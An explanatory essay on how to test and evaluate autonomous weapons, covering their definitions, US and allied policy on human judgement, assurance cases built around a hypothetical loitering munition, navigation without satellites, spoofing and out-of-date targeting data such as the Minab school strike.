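# Evaluating autonomous weapons: what they know, how they behave, how fast they decide, and whether humans stay in control

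## What an autonomous weapon is, and what range and cost leave out

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once activated. Armed forces have had some for decades. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both formerly of the Pentagon, cite two that the United States fielded in the 1980s: the Patriot air-defence missile system and the Close-In Weapon System, a shipborne gun. Both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Image-recognition software has since let small weapons look for more kinds of target. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes a munition, feasible today, that flies to an area, switches on its seeker and searches for Russian tanks.

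About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), partly because they doubt that such weapons can comply with the law of war. The United States government does not support a ban. In 2018 it argued that weapons that identify and engage targets automatically can hit military objectives more accurately, with less danger to civilians. Both positions rest partly on claims about how the weapons perform. Those claims can be checked through test and evaluation, which means gathering evidence about a system's performance and judging that performance against stated criteria.

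The example here is a hypothetical loitering munition, an expendable flying weapon that waits over an area until it finds a target and then strikes it. It spends up to 30 minutes searching a 10 km by 10 km area for air-defence radar vehicles. All figures for this weapon are illustrative.

### The steps of an attack

Horowitz and Kahn divide military action into three stages: a government decides to start an operation, commanders and their staffs work out what to strike during it, and operators use particular weapons against those targets. Some armed forces already use artificial intelligence (AI) software in the second stage to recommend possible targets to commanders. Horowitz and Kahn do not count that software as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, disagrees and would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select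 targets and direct munitions onto them.

Each use of a weapon also involves a sequence of steps. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy also cited as Directive 3000.09, lists the functions that a machine may perform: acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking the selected targets, timing the shot, and guiding the weapon to the target. The invented munition would roughly follow this order. It flies to the box and searches. Its sensor detects a vehicle, and its software tracks the vehicle and classifies it as an air-defence radar or something else. Then either a person or the software decides to attack the vehicle, the munition dives, and the warhead explodes.

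Machines now do a good deal of this work. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine, although a typical strike with one small piloted drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. The disputed step is selection, which means choosing a particular target. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine's reference to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

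### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. The American definitions are the most widely used, and they depend on the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. They may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for an update.

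A semi-autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, is meant to attack only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. With the AIM-120 air-to-air missile, for example, the pilot picks the enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile's own radar seeker refines its path. People often describe this arrangement as having a human "in the loop", which can mislead because the human's part may end at launch. *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms* (Lipton, 2023) notes that crews generally cannot recall homing munitions after launching them.

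An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but it is designed so that an operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The operator is described as being "on the loop". The Phalanx Close-In Weapon System is operator-supervised when it fires automatically at incoming missiles while its crew watches. The Department of Defense classes supervised weapons as autonomous because the operator can stop them but doesn't have to approve each shot.

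The most autonomous weapons operate with the human "out of the loop", meaning nobody is watching. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s that homes in on radar transmissions. It can circle an area for up to nine hours and attack without human supervision, according to CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*.

The Harpy also shows that the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is unclear. Its operators choose an area and a kind of target, and the munition selects the particular radar. Under the American definitions, a "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of tanks, not a general class of targets or a model of tank. On that reading, no operator has selected the Harpy's target, so the weapon is autonomous. Yet the same glossary counts some homing munitions that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous,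 provided the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only targets the operator has selected. If a crew has located one enemy radar, knows of no other transmitter nearby, and launches a Harpy at it, the semi-autonomous label is defensible. The label no longer fits if the crew sends an identical Harpy over the same area to attack whatever radar starts transmitting.

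In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026), Tan calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous and adds a harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Tan asks whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, and whether it would then still be attacking the group that a human selected. Tan also argues that an armed force's choices matter as much as the engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack, so a potentially autonomous weapon is used as a semi-autonomous one.

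Even specialists can struggle to classify a single system consistently. CSIS states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and, in the next sentence, describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that autonomy is a spectrum and that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, had already recommended judging autonomy function by function rather than weapon by weapon, which is more workable for an evaluator. The invented munition counts as autonomous because its operator has chosen a box and a type of vehicle but no individual target. An evaluator can't tell from that label how well the munition recognises a radar vehicle or what it does at the edge of the box.

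### Three rules of the law of war

The law of war binds the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, whatever weapon they use. Three of its rules matter most here.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

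An enemy air-defence radar vehicle is a lawful target, so distinction largely requires the invented munition to tell a radar vehicle from a lorry with a mast. Proportionality also depends on the vehicle's surroundings, which might be an empty field or a full clinic, and on the value of destroying it. That value depends on the commander's plan, which no sensor on the munition can observe. In 2017, SIPRI thought it debatable whether proportionality and precautions could, or should, ever be put in a form that a computer could reason with. Machine perception has improved a great deal since then, but better perception would not reveal the commander's plan.

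In practice, a human has to make the proportionality judgement before launch, for the whole box and the whole half hour. That judgement can become outdated before the half hour is over, because a civilian lorry at 40 km/h crosses the box in 15 minutes.

### What range and cost leave out

Weapons buyers have traditionally asked about range, accuracy and cost. These questions are reasonable, since an army that runs out of munitions can't protect anyone, and cost still comes first in official statements. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November 2026 gives the planned Autonomous Warfare Command the aim of "winning the cost exchange", meaning spending less on an attack or a defence than the enemy loses by it.

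In an invented example, munition A costs $20,000 and hits the intended target in 50% of attacks, while munition B costs $60,000 and does so in 90%. The cost of a correct hit is the price divided by the hit rate, which gives $40,000 for A and about $66,700 for B. A is much better by this measure.

To get 90 correct hits, a force needs 180 of munition A, at $3.6 million, and 90 of them go astray. It needs 100 of munition B, at $6 million, and 10 go astray. Choosing B costs $2.4 million more and avoids 80 stray attacks, which works out to $30,000 for each one avoided. Anyone who puts the average harm of a stray attack above $30,000 should prefer B, even on purely financial grounds.

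But these figures can't be used to calculate an average harm, because they don't include where the strays went. Suppose munition A disarms itself whenever it loses its target, so that all 90 of its strays fall inert into fields, while munition B's 10 strays are high-confidence attacks on buses. Then the more expensive and more accurate weapon is the worse one. If the facts were swapped, A would be far worse than a buyer would judge from its price. The law of war also doesn't let savings on correct hits offset an attack on a bus, so even a complete table of costs would be the wrong basis for that part of the judgement.

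Range has a similar problem as a measure. A weapon that flies further or waits longer gives its user more reach, but it also has more ground to search, relies on older information about who is there, and is more likely to lose contact with its operator on the way.

Some in the arms trade also consider the old measures insufficient, for their own reasons. DefenseScoop's *How adaptive weapons and trusted autonomy are reshaping the future of fires* (2026), an article sponsored by the contractor GDIT, calls accuracy "just the baseline" against a strong opponent and describes winning commanders' trust as the last barrier to autonomous weapons. An Army officer quoted there, Lieutenant Colonel William Taylor, expects a commander to base that trust on what about 680 soldiers say about the weapon, regardless of what the programme office reports. He may well be right about how trust arises, but the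 soldiers' opinions are weak evidence about rare failures, because soldiers who have watched a few dozen successful flights have had little chance to see a failure that occurs once in a thousand flights.

### Jamming and three further criteria

Electronic warfare has made the gap more pressing. According to CSIS, today's unmanned systems depend on a continuous link to an operator to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire, and most of them crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link. Jammers also attack satellite navigation. Ryan Tseng, president of the software company Shield AI, told Aviation Week in June 2026 that such interference had reduced the kill rate of GPS-guided munitions to below 5%, while the best autonomous weapons now exceed 75%. Those are a vendor's figures for the kind of product it sells. Like the cost of a correct hit, a kill rate also leaves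 out what happened in the attacks that failed, which could be up to a quarter of the total even for the best autonomous weapons.

When a munition flies on without a link or a satellite fix, no person can correct its position, confirm its target or break off its attack. Whatever replaces that person has to be on board before launch. This is why an evaluation needs three criteria in addition to range and cost.

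*Onboard knowledge* is what the weapon can establish without outside contact: its position, its limits, what its sensors detect and its level of confidence. The evaluator would check whether the invented munition can detect that the wind has carried it out of the box, and whether it is right nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence.

*Verifiable behaviour* is conduct that proof, enforced limits or tests can show to stay within stated bounds, such as never attacking outside a set area or after the thirtieth minute. "It behaves responsibly" doesn't qualify because it states no such bound.

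*Decision speed* is the time from first detection to the commitment to attack, including the share left to a human. It matters most in missile defence, where a slow decision is useless. According to the revised American doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A munition that can stay over its search area for half an hour has more time, though a radar crew that has just transmitted may soon switch off and drive away.

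A weapon can do well on all three and still not be under human control. Suppose that 98 of every 100 vehicles the invented munition identifies as radars are radars, that it stayed inside its box in every test, and that it commits to an attack three seconds after detection. Its operator does not know that a clinic opened that morning beside the road where the radar stands. The munition finds a real radar vehicle inside the box, within its time limit, and dives. Even with a working link, nobody could have understood what was about to happen and stopped it in three seconds.

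Many states and campaigners would say that such an attack lacks the meaningful human control they demand, in which humans understand, direct and answer for each use of force. The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser. According to the Congressional Research Service, it calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require manual control. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also says that American policy does not require a human in the loop. A defender of the looser standard would look for human judgement in the choice of box, target type and half hour. That defence depends on what the operator knew about the box at launch and could still do afterwards, and an evaluator cannot learn either from the munition's scores.

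## Turning legal and policy rules into claims that can be tested

The rules for autonomous weapons rely on words such as "appropriate", "sufficient" and "meaningful". An evaluator can't test the invented munition against those words until someone defines what result counts as a failure. The American policy, Directive 3000.09, is a good place to start because parts of it already read like test instructions.

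### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense issued this version of the directive in January 2023. It applies to the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover mines, cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or anything that isn't a weapon. It therefore does not cover software that only recommends targets to a commander, provided the department agrees with Horowitz and Kahn that such software is not a weapon.

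The central rule is that a weapon must be designed so that its commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. Testing, training and tactics must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon meets three more specific requirements.

The weapon has to work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adaptive enemies who take practicable countermeasures. The trials therefore need an opposing team that is allowed to move the radar, drape nets over it, set out decoys, jam the munition, and change its methods after seeing what worked. Fifty flights over an empty range against a parked radar vehicle would not meet the requirement, even if every flight hit.

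The weapon must also complete each attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. This requirement comes closest to a ready-made test because it specifies both a condition and the required response. If the enemy has jammed the munition's link, the weapon can't reach an operator, so the only permitted response is to end the attack.

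Finally, the weapon has to be robust enough "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The glossary's definition of failure includes malfunctions, coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so a manufacturer can't exclude a trial from the results just because a decoy fooled the seeker. Under the glossary's definition, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives"; it does not mean never engaging targets.

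The definition of an unintended engagement is broad too. It includes attacks on people or objects that nobody meant to target, and collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The attack beside the newly opened clinic could therefore count as unintended, even though the munition hit a real radar vehicle.

Several smaller requirements can also be tested. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software on new data, and check that safety features still work after later changes. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials and a legal review.

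The Department of Defense directive doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, hit rate or number of trials. Its wording is weakest on AI, where tests have to show that the software is robust "according to design requirements". If the programme office has written undemanding requirements, the munition can pass this test and still be poor at telling a radar from a lorry.

### Whether the directive has changed

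On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum that ordered an update, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Ninety days from then is 3 September, which fits the early-September deadline in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No published revision has been found, and Horowitz and Kahn's October article for the Council on Foreign Relations still linked to the January 2023 text. An unpublished revision is possible, since the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it publicly, according to NDTV.

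Accounts of the last revision differ on what it changed. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official news item, described the core of the policy as unchanged since 2012. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new text seemed designed to ease such weapons into the arsenal. The two accounts are compatible, because a department can keep a rule and make the process of meeting it easier. Evaluators should record which version of the rules a weapon passed, especially as the White House now wants the directive reviewed every year.

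The memorandum also defines some of the terms that a revised directive would have to follow. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". To test for robustness in this sense, testers would have to fly the munition in worse weather than its makers claim it can handle and see how it fails.

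The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A munition that flies for half an hour with its link jammed is hard to reconcile with this definition, because nobody can monitor or correct it. The Pentagon could argue that onboard limits count as corrective action, or it could restrict such weapons to places where the link works. It would not need that argument under the 2023 directive, which lets a weapon end the attack.

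### How Britain, NATO and Australia put it

American allies use similar words with different emphases. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several of them. Version 1.1 of Joint Service Publication 936, dated November 2024, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" for British forces. The wider British policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles for AI, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

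These differences could change the result of an evaluation. An operator can finish exercising judgement before launch by choosing the box, the target type and the half hour, whereas oversight more naturally means watching what happens afterwards. An evaluator applying the British phrase to the invented munition would ask who can see it at minute 20 and what that person can do. But the British phrase also includes the word "appropriate", so an official could argue that no oversight is appropriate for a jammed munition.

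Britain also draws on both sides of the international debate. It uses the phrase "meaningful human control", as do the states that want firmer limits, but ties it to context, as the Americans do. Australia has stayed closer to the American position. It did not join the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in a joint statement to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons in September 2025. The Cove describes Australia's position in that group as "permissive in form" and aligned with AUKUS, its defence pact with Britain and the United States.

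### "Meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment"

Meaningful human control applies to each use of force, while the American standard applies to the weapon's design and to the people who authorise and operate it. If, at minute 20, the invented munition strikes a radar vehicle that nobody had seen at launch, many supporters of meaningful control would say that no human directed that attack. The Pentagon could reply that the commander directed it through the choices made at launch.

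Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, objects that the American phrase is undefined. People well outside the campaign agree on this point, including Tan, who writes in Just Security that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition. Tan notes that the United States defended the vagueness in a 2016 statement at the United Nations, arguing that the right level of judgement varies with the environment in which a weapon operates. According to Tan, the relevant factors include the weapon's function, the time available to engage, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. Tan considers "meaningful human control" equally ambiguous.

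The American reply is right that the standard should vary with the setting. A crew defending a ship from a missile has seconds to respond, and a rule that made them approve each shot could get them killed. The crew of a loitering munition may have minutes. But the standard still has to be specified for each setting. Speed limits vary from road to road, but each is a definite number, so it is possible to tell when a driver has broken one. If nobody writes down the level of human judgement required for a particular munition in a particular kind of operation, officials can call whatever level it has appropriate, and no test result could show otherwise.

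In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the phrase into a list of required features, according to the Arms Control Association. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind target selection. An inspector could check that a munition has most of these features, but that would not show that the features work in use. An abort button, for example, is useless if its signal is jammed or the munition's dive lasts only three seconds.

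Horowitz and Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, are wary of the bill for a different reason. They describe it as dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation" and count it among the policy decisions already affected by misunderstandings about autonomy. They have a point about writing details into law that will become outdated. The alternative is for the Pentagon to write the details itself, but it has not done at least some of that work. Its revised targeting doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

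International negotiators have moved slowly too. In September 2026 they agreed on basic elements for defining autonomous weapons, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). For now, evaluators have to turn the rules into testable claims themselves, one weapon at a time.

### What an assurance case is

An assurance case is a set of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that links the two. Engineers have long used a version of it, the safety case, for railways, nuclear plants and oil platforms. Whoever writes the case starts with one broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each can be settled with evidence. They must then explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim, and why the smaller claims together establish the broad one.

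Writing the argument down exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a folder of test reports. Suppose the invented munition attacked 48 of 50 radar vehicles in trials, and the manufacturer offers this as evidence that it attacks only radar vehicles. If the test range held no lorries or other objects that it could have attacked by mistake, the result doesn't support that claim. It supports a different claim, that the munition can find radar vehicles.

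A case can also be well organised and wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe and collected evidence to support that view. One defence is to write next to each claim, before the trials begin, what evidence would refute it.

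### The munition's operating envelope

The claims also need a scope, which the operating envelope provides. This is the set of places, times, target types, weather and enemy actions for which someone claims that the weapon works. An illustrative envelope for the munition might read as follows:

- **Area and time:** one box of 10 km by 10 km, for no more than 30 minutes from entering it. The box is open farmland with no town or village in it, and no more than 40 civilian vehicles an hour use its roads.
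- **Targets:** three named models of air-defence radar vehicle, with the antenna raised.
- **Weather:** day or night, visibility of at least 3 km, wind up to 12 metres per second, no lying snow.
- **Enemy action:** loss of the control link for the whole flight, loss of satellite navigation for up to ten minutes, camouflage nets, and inflatable decoys.

Each line of this envelope excludes something, and the exclusions matter as much as what it permits. The envelope excludes a radar vehicle with its antenna folded for travel because the vehicle then looks more like an ordinary lorry. It limits traffic because every passing lorry is another chance for a false identification, so the same software will make more mistakes beside a motorway than on a quiet farm road.

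Whoever sets a weapon's operating envelope, the conditions in which it is cleared for use, can make the claims easier to meet by narrowing those conditions. A munition cleared only for windless desert afternoons might pass every test and still be of little use. A wider envelope is more useful but takes far more evidence to support. Commanders tend to want the weapon most on nights when conditions are bad, so the envelope should be based on the missions they expect to fly, not on the trials the manufacturer has already passed.

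The crew or the munition must also be able to detect when conditions leave the envelope. The crew can check the wind forecast and the traffic before launch. If fog comes in at minute 15 while the link is jammed, only the munition can detect it. A limit in the manual gives no protection in flight if neither the crew nor the munition can tell when it has been exceeded.

### From the commander's intention to five claims

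The broad claim is that the munition attacks only what the commander intended when used inside this envelope. The table breaks this claim into five parts. Both the weapon and the thresholds are invented.

| Claim | Measure | Threshold | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It attacks the right kind of object | Precision: of the objects it declares to be targets, the share that are radar vehicles of the three listed models | At least 95% in each type of weather, with and without decoys | A lower share in any one of those conditions, even if the average passes |
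| It stays within the box and the half hour | Place and time of each impact, taken from instruments on the range | No impact outside the box or after minute 30 | One such impact |
| It ends an attack when it loses its grounds for it | Share of planted faults, such as a lost track or a false position, after which it disarms within two seconds | At least 99% | A lower share, or one type of fault that it repeatedly ignores |
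| The commander's judgement at launch still holds at impact | How often a civilian comes within 200 m of a radar vehicle between the crew's last look and the impact | At most once in 100 missions | Surveillance of similar areas that shows it happening more often |
| It does the job | Share of the radar vehicles in the box that it finds and attacks | At least 60% | A lower share against an opposing team that hides and moves them |

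For the second claim, the evaluator has to decide whether the munition must commit to the attack by minute 30 or hit the target by then. The Department of Defense wants attacks completed within the intended time, which suggests that the deadline applies to the impact. If the dive lasts 15 seconds, the munition must not commit to an attack after 29 minutes and 45 seconds. It also has to allow for a target that is driving towards the edge of the box.

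The third claim is a testable version of the directive's requirement that a weapon end an attack or request help. Testers can deliberately create faults by driving the radar vehicle behind a barn, swapping it for a lorry, or feeding the munition false satellite signals. A munition that disarms and falls into a field passes, even though the flight achieves nothing and uses up a munition.

Unlike the other claims, the fourth rests mostly on evidence that has nothing to do with the munition's software. It concerns the commander's proportionality judgement, which nobody can revise in flight if the link is jammed. Whether that judgement holds depends on how quickly people move around in such places, which an evaluator can learn by watching similar farmland for a few hundred half-hour periods. If farm workers walked past the radar every day at noon, the claim would be false for noon, and the envelope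 would have to exclude that hour. The claim would fail altogether in an area where civilians often flee along the roads. Even if the claim passes, the commander must still decide whether the possible harm is excessive. Testing whether the crew understood the munition well enough to make a real judgement requires separate trials of the crew.

The fifth claim is needed because a munition that never attacked could not violate the other four. Engineers can usually raise precision by raising the confidence level the software requires before an attack, but the munition then fails to attack more real radars. The thresholds for the first and fifth claims have to be set together, or a manufacturer will meet each one with a different setting of the same software.

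Even a munition that passes all five will sometimes attack the wrong thing. If a force makes 200 attacks at a precision of 95%, about ten of them will be on something other than a listed radar vehicle, so the word "only" makes the broad claim strictly false. An accurate claim would be that the munition attacks other things no more often than a stated rate, which a named official has accepted.

The commander's intention may itself be unlawful. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then picked the specific target, apparently the propane tanks. If that account is right, the drone may have done what its operators wanted, in which case an assurance case built on the commander's intention would count the strike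 as a success. Such a case therefore needs a separate check on whether the orders were lawful.

### Who should set the thresholds

The directive divides this work among several offices. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The director of operational test and evaluation oversees standards for realistic trials and judges whether the weapons under that office's oversight have met them. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses what the armed forces need a weapon to do. The Department of Defense also wants stricter testing where an unintended engagement would do more harm. For example, a 95% threshold that might be tolerable over empty farmland might be indefensible near a town.

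No one can use a scientific method to choose between 95% and 99%. Over 200 attacks, 95% means about ten mistaken attacks and 99% means about two, but the stricter setting may let more radars survive to shoot down aircraft. An evaluator has no special authority to make that tradeoff. A manufacturer obviously benefits from a number its product already meets. Commanders know the value of the target but will feel pressure to accept more risk to civilians when their own people are in danger. Lawyers can say that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, but they can't derive a percentage from that rule.

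Senior civilian officials who answer to a legislature should therefore set the thresholds, after advice from commanders and lawyers. They should approve them before the trials, because thresholds chosen afterwards tend to be set just below the results. The evaluator should refuse thresholds that nobody can measure, then report whether the munition met the rest. People living where the munition is used have no say under this arrangement, which is one reason many states want a treaty to set a common minimum rather than let each armed force set its own.

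The evaluators' independence also matters. The under secretary who oversees the thresholds also oversees developmental testing and helps decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter formal development, so a separate operational test office is a valuable check. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adaptive enemies, which it could hardly do well after such a cut.

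### Whether control over killing can be tested at all

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would reject this whole approach. They see control over killing as a moral relation between people, in which the person who kills has to recognise the other as a human being, have reasons for the killing, and bear responsibility for it. None of the five claims is about the crew inside an air-defence radar vehicle. Raising the precision from 95% to 99.9% would not provide a person who meets those moral requirements, so a weapon could pass every item on the checklist and still be wrong in their view.

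I don't expect an evaluator to refute this, and the tests don't depend on refuting it. A failed test can rule out control, even if no number of passed tests can establish it. This is because control over killing surely requires at least that the human has some idea of what the weapon will attack. Suppose that, before each trial, the crew marks which of 20 vehicles in the box the munition would attack if it saw them, and does no better than chance. Then the crew did not control the choice of target in any sense, moral or otherwise.

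Critics fairly reply that institutions read more than this into a pass. Once the munition has met five thresholds, a minister will be tempted to tell parliament that it is under meaningful human control and cite the evaluator's report as proof. Evaluators can make this harder by reporting the trial result, that the crew predicted the munition's targets in 19 of 20 trials, and leaving out the word "control". Some people believe that no machine should ever select a human target. Their case for a prohibition doesn't depend on trial results, and would hold even if the munition never made a mistake.

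## Testing what the weapon knows

Most claims in the munition's assurance case depend on things it must establish by itself once the enemy jams its link. It needs its own position to stay in the box and a working clock to keep to the half-hour limit. It can avoid a hospital only if somebody has stored the hospital's location. It also has to tell a radar vehicle from a lorry, and report when the picture is too poor to do so. Evaluators should test these abilities separately, because a munition can be excellent at one and bad at another.

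### Position without satellites

A munition without a satellite signal has to work out its position from its own movement. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and turning, and a camera can measure how fast the ground moves past. Small errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts. The invented munition's envelope allows ten minutes without satellites, in which it covers 18 km at 30 metres per second. If it drifts by 2% of the distance it flies, it ends up 360 m from its estimated position. To stay inside the box, it would have to keep about 400 m away from every edge, which removes 15% of the search area.

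Drones can use landmarks to correct the drift. In *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025) describe their winning entry in a German contest that required drones to follow a 9 km course below 25 m without satellite navigation. Only three of the nine teams managed autonomous flights of more than 100 m. The winning drone scanned nearby trees and buildings with a laser and matched their heights to a stored map. On flights of roughly a kilometre, its typical position error was at most about 11 m, while the uncorrected estimate was up to 53 m off. These figures are approximate because the team had to reconstruct the drone's true path partly by hand, from landmarks in its footage.

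The correction worked less well over open fields, where the drone had little to match, and on two flights it made the estimate slightly worse. That is discouraging for a munition meant to operate over open farmland. A munition that flies higher could instead compare its camera images with satellite photographs, a method Werner and colleagues consider viable at altitude but not close to the ground.

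Testers can check all this on an instrumented range by jamming the satellite signal at different points in the flight and comparing the munition's estimated position with the range's own tracking. They should also check the munition's estimate of its error. If its software draws a circle meant to contain the true position 95% of the time, the circle should contain it in about 95 of every 100 checks. A munition that is 400 m off can still keep away from the edge if it reports a possible error of 400 m, but one that is 100 m off and reports 10 m may cross it. Testers can also start a flight with a false position. Werner and colleagues did this once, setting the drone's position 32 m off, and the error fell to about 4 m after the drone had passed some trees.

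False satellite signals are worse than missing ones because the munition may not detect that anything is wrong. In a simulation in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), a gradually changing false signal pushed a drone up to 5.62 m off its position while its telemetry showed no displacement. A built-in alarm went off only when the false signal stopped abruptly. A camera tracked the drift to within a few centimetres until the landmarks it relied on left its view. Five metres hardly matters in a 10 km box, but a patient enemy might push a munition much further. Testers can produce false signals with anything from hobbyists' software radios to commercial simulators, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). Their tests need to include gradual changes, since a munition that detects sudden jumps may still miss them.

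### Boundaries and clocks

The box is a set of coordinates that someone enters before launch. Testers should deliberately enter them incorrectly, for instance by swapping latitude and longitude or using a different map grid for one corner. The munition passes if it rejects the box or displays it in a way that makes the crew notice the mistake.

The boundary applies to the target as well as to the munition. The munition locates a vehicle by adding a measured direction and distance to its own estimated position, so errors in both can add up. If its position estimate is off by 300 m and its sensor adds another 50 m of error, a vehicle that it places 200 m inside the boundary may be 150 m outside it.

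Time limits need their own tests. Many devices take the time from satellites, so a false signal can shift the clock along with the position. A restart could also reset the clock. During one of the contest flights, a faulty Wi-Fi card restarted the winning drone's computer. If the invented munition restarted at minute 22 and began counting from zero, it would treat the next 30 minutes as permitted. Testers should briefly interrupt its power in flight and then check the time it reports. These tests show whether the munition can detect that it has reached a limit, but not whether it then stops, which is a matter of behaviour.

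### Stored data that is out of date

A munition that correctly follows its list of protected sites can still attack a school if the list is wrong. On 28 February 2026 two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the American targeting database still classed the site as military. Walls separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils, according to a Reuters report published by TimesLIVE, *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026).

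Some American staff expected Maven, Palantir's planning software for the Pentagon, to flag outdated information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault, the Los Angeles Times reported. The account of the strike relies on unnamed officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released. The missiles were flying to a planned target, so no autonomous weapon chose the school. But a munition carrying data from the same database would have had the same error, however good its navigation.

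The age of the list at loading usually matters much more than the length of the flight. Suppose that a protected site opens, closes or moves in an area like the box about once every 100 weeks. A list checked yesterday then has about one chance in 700 of being out of date, and a half-hour flight adds almost nothing. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that the satellite imagery behind the Minab strike was about seven years old. At the assumed rate, an area would average between three and four changes in that time. War makes changes more frequent, as medical posts open and displaced families move into empty buildings. Even a list that was correct at launch can become wrong during the flight, and a munition with a jammed link can't receive the correction.

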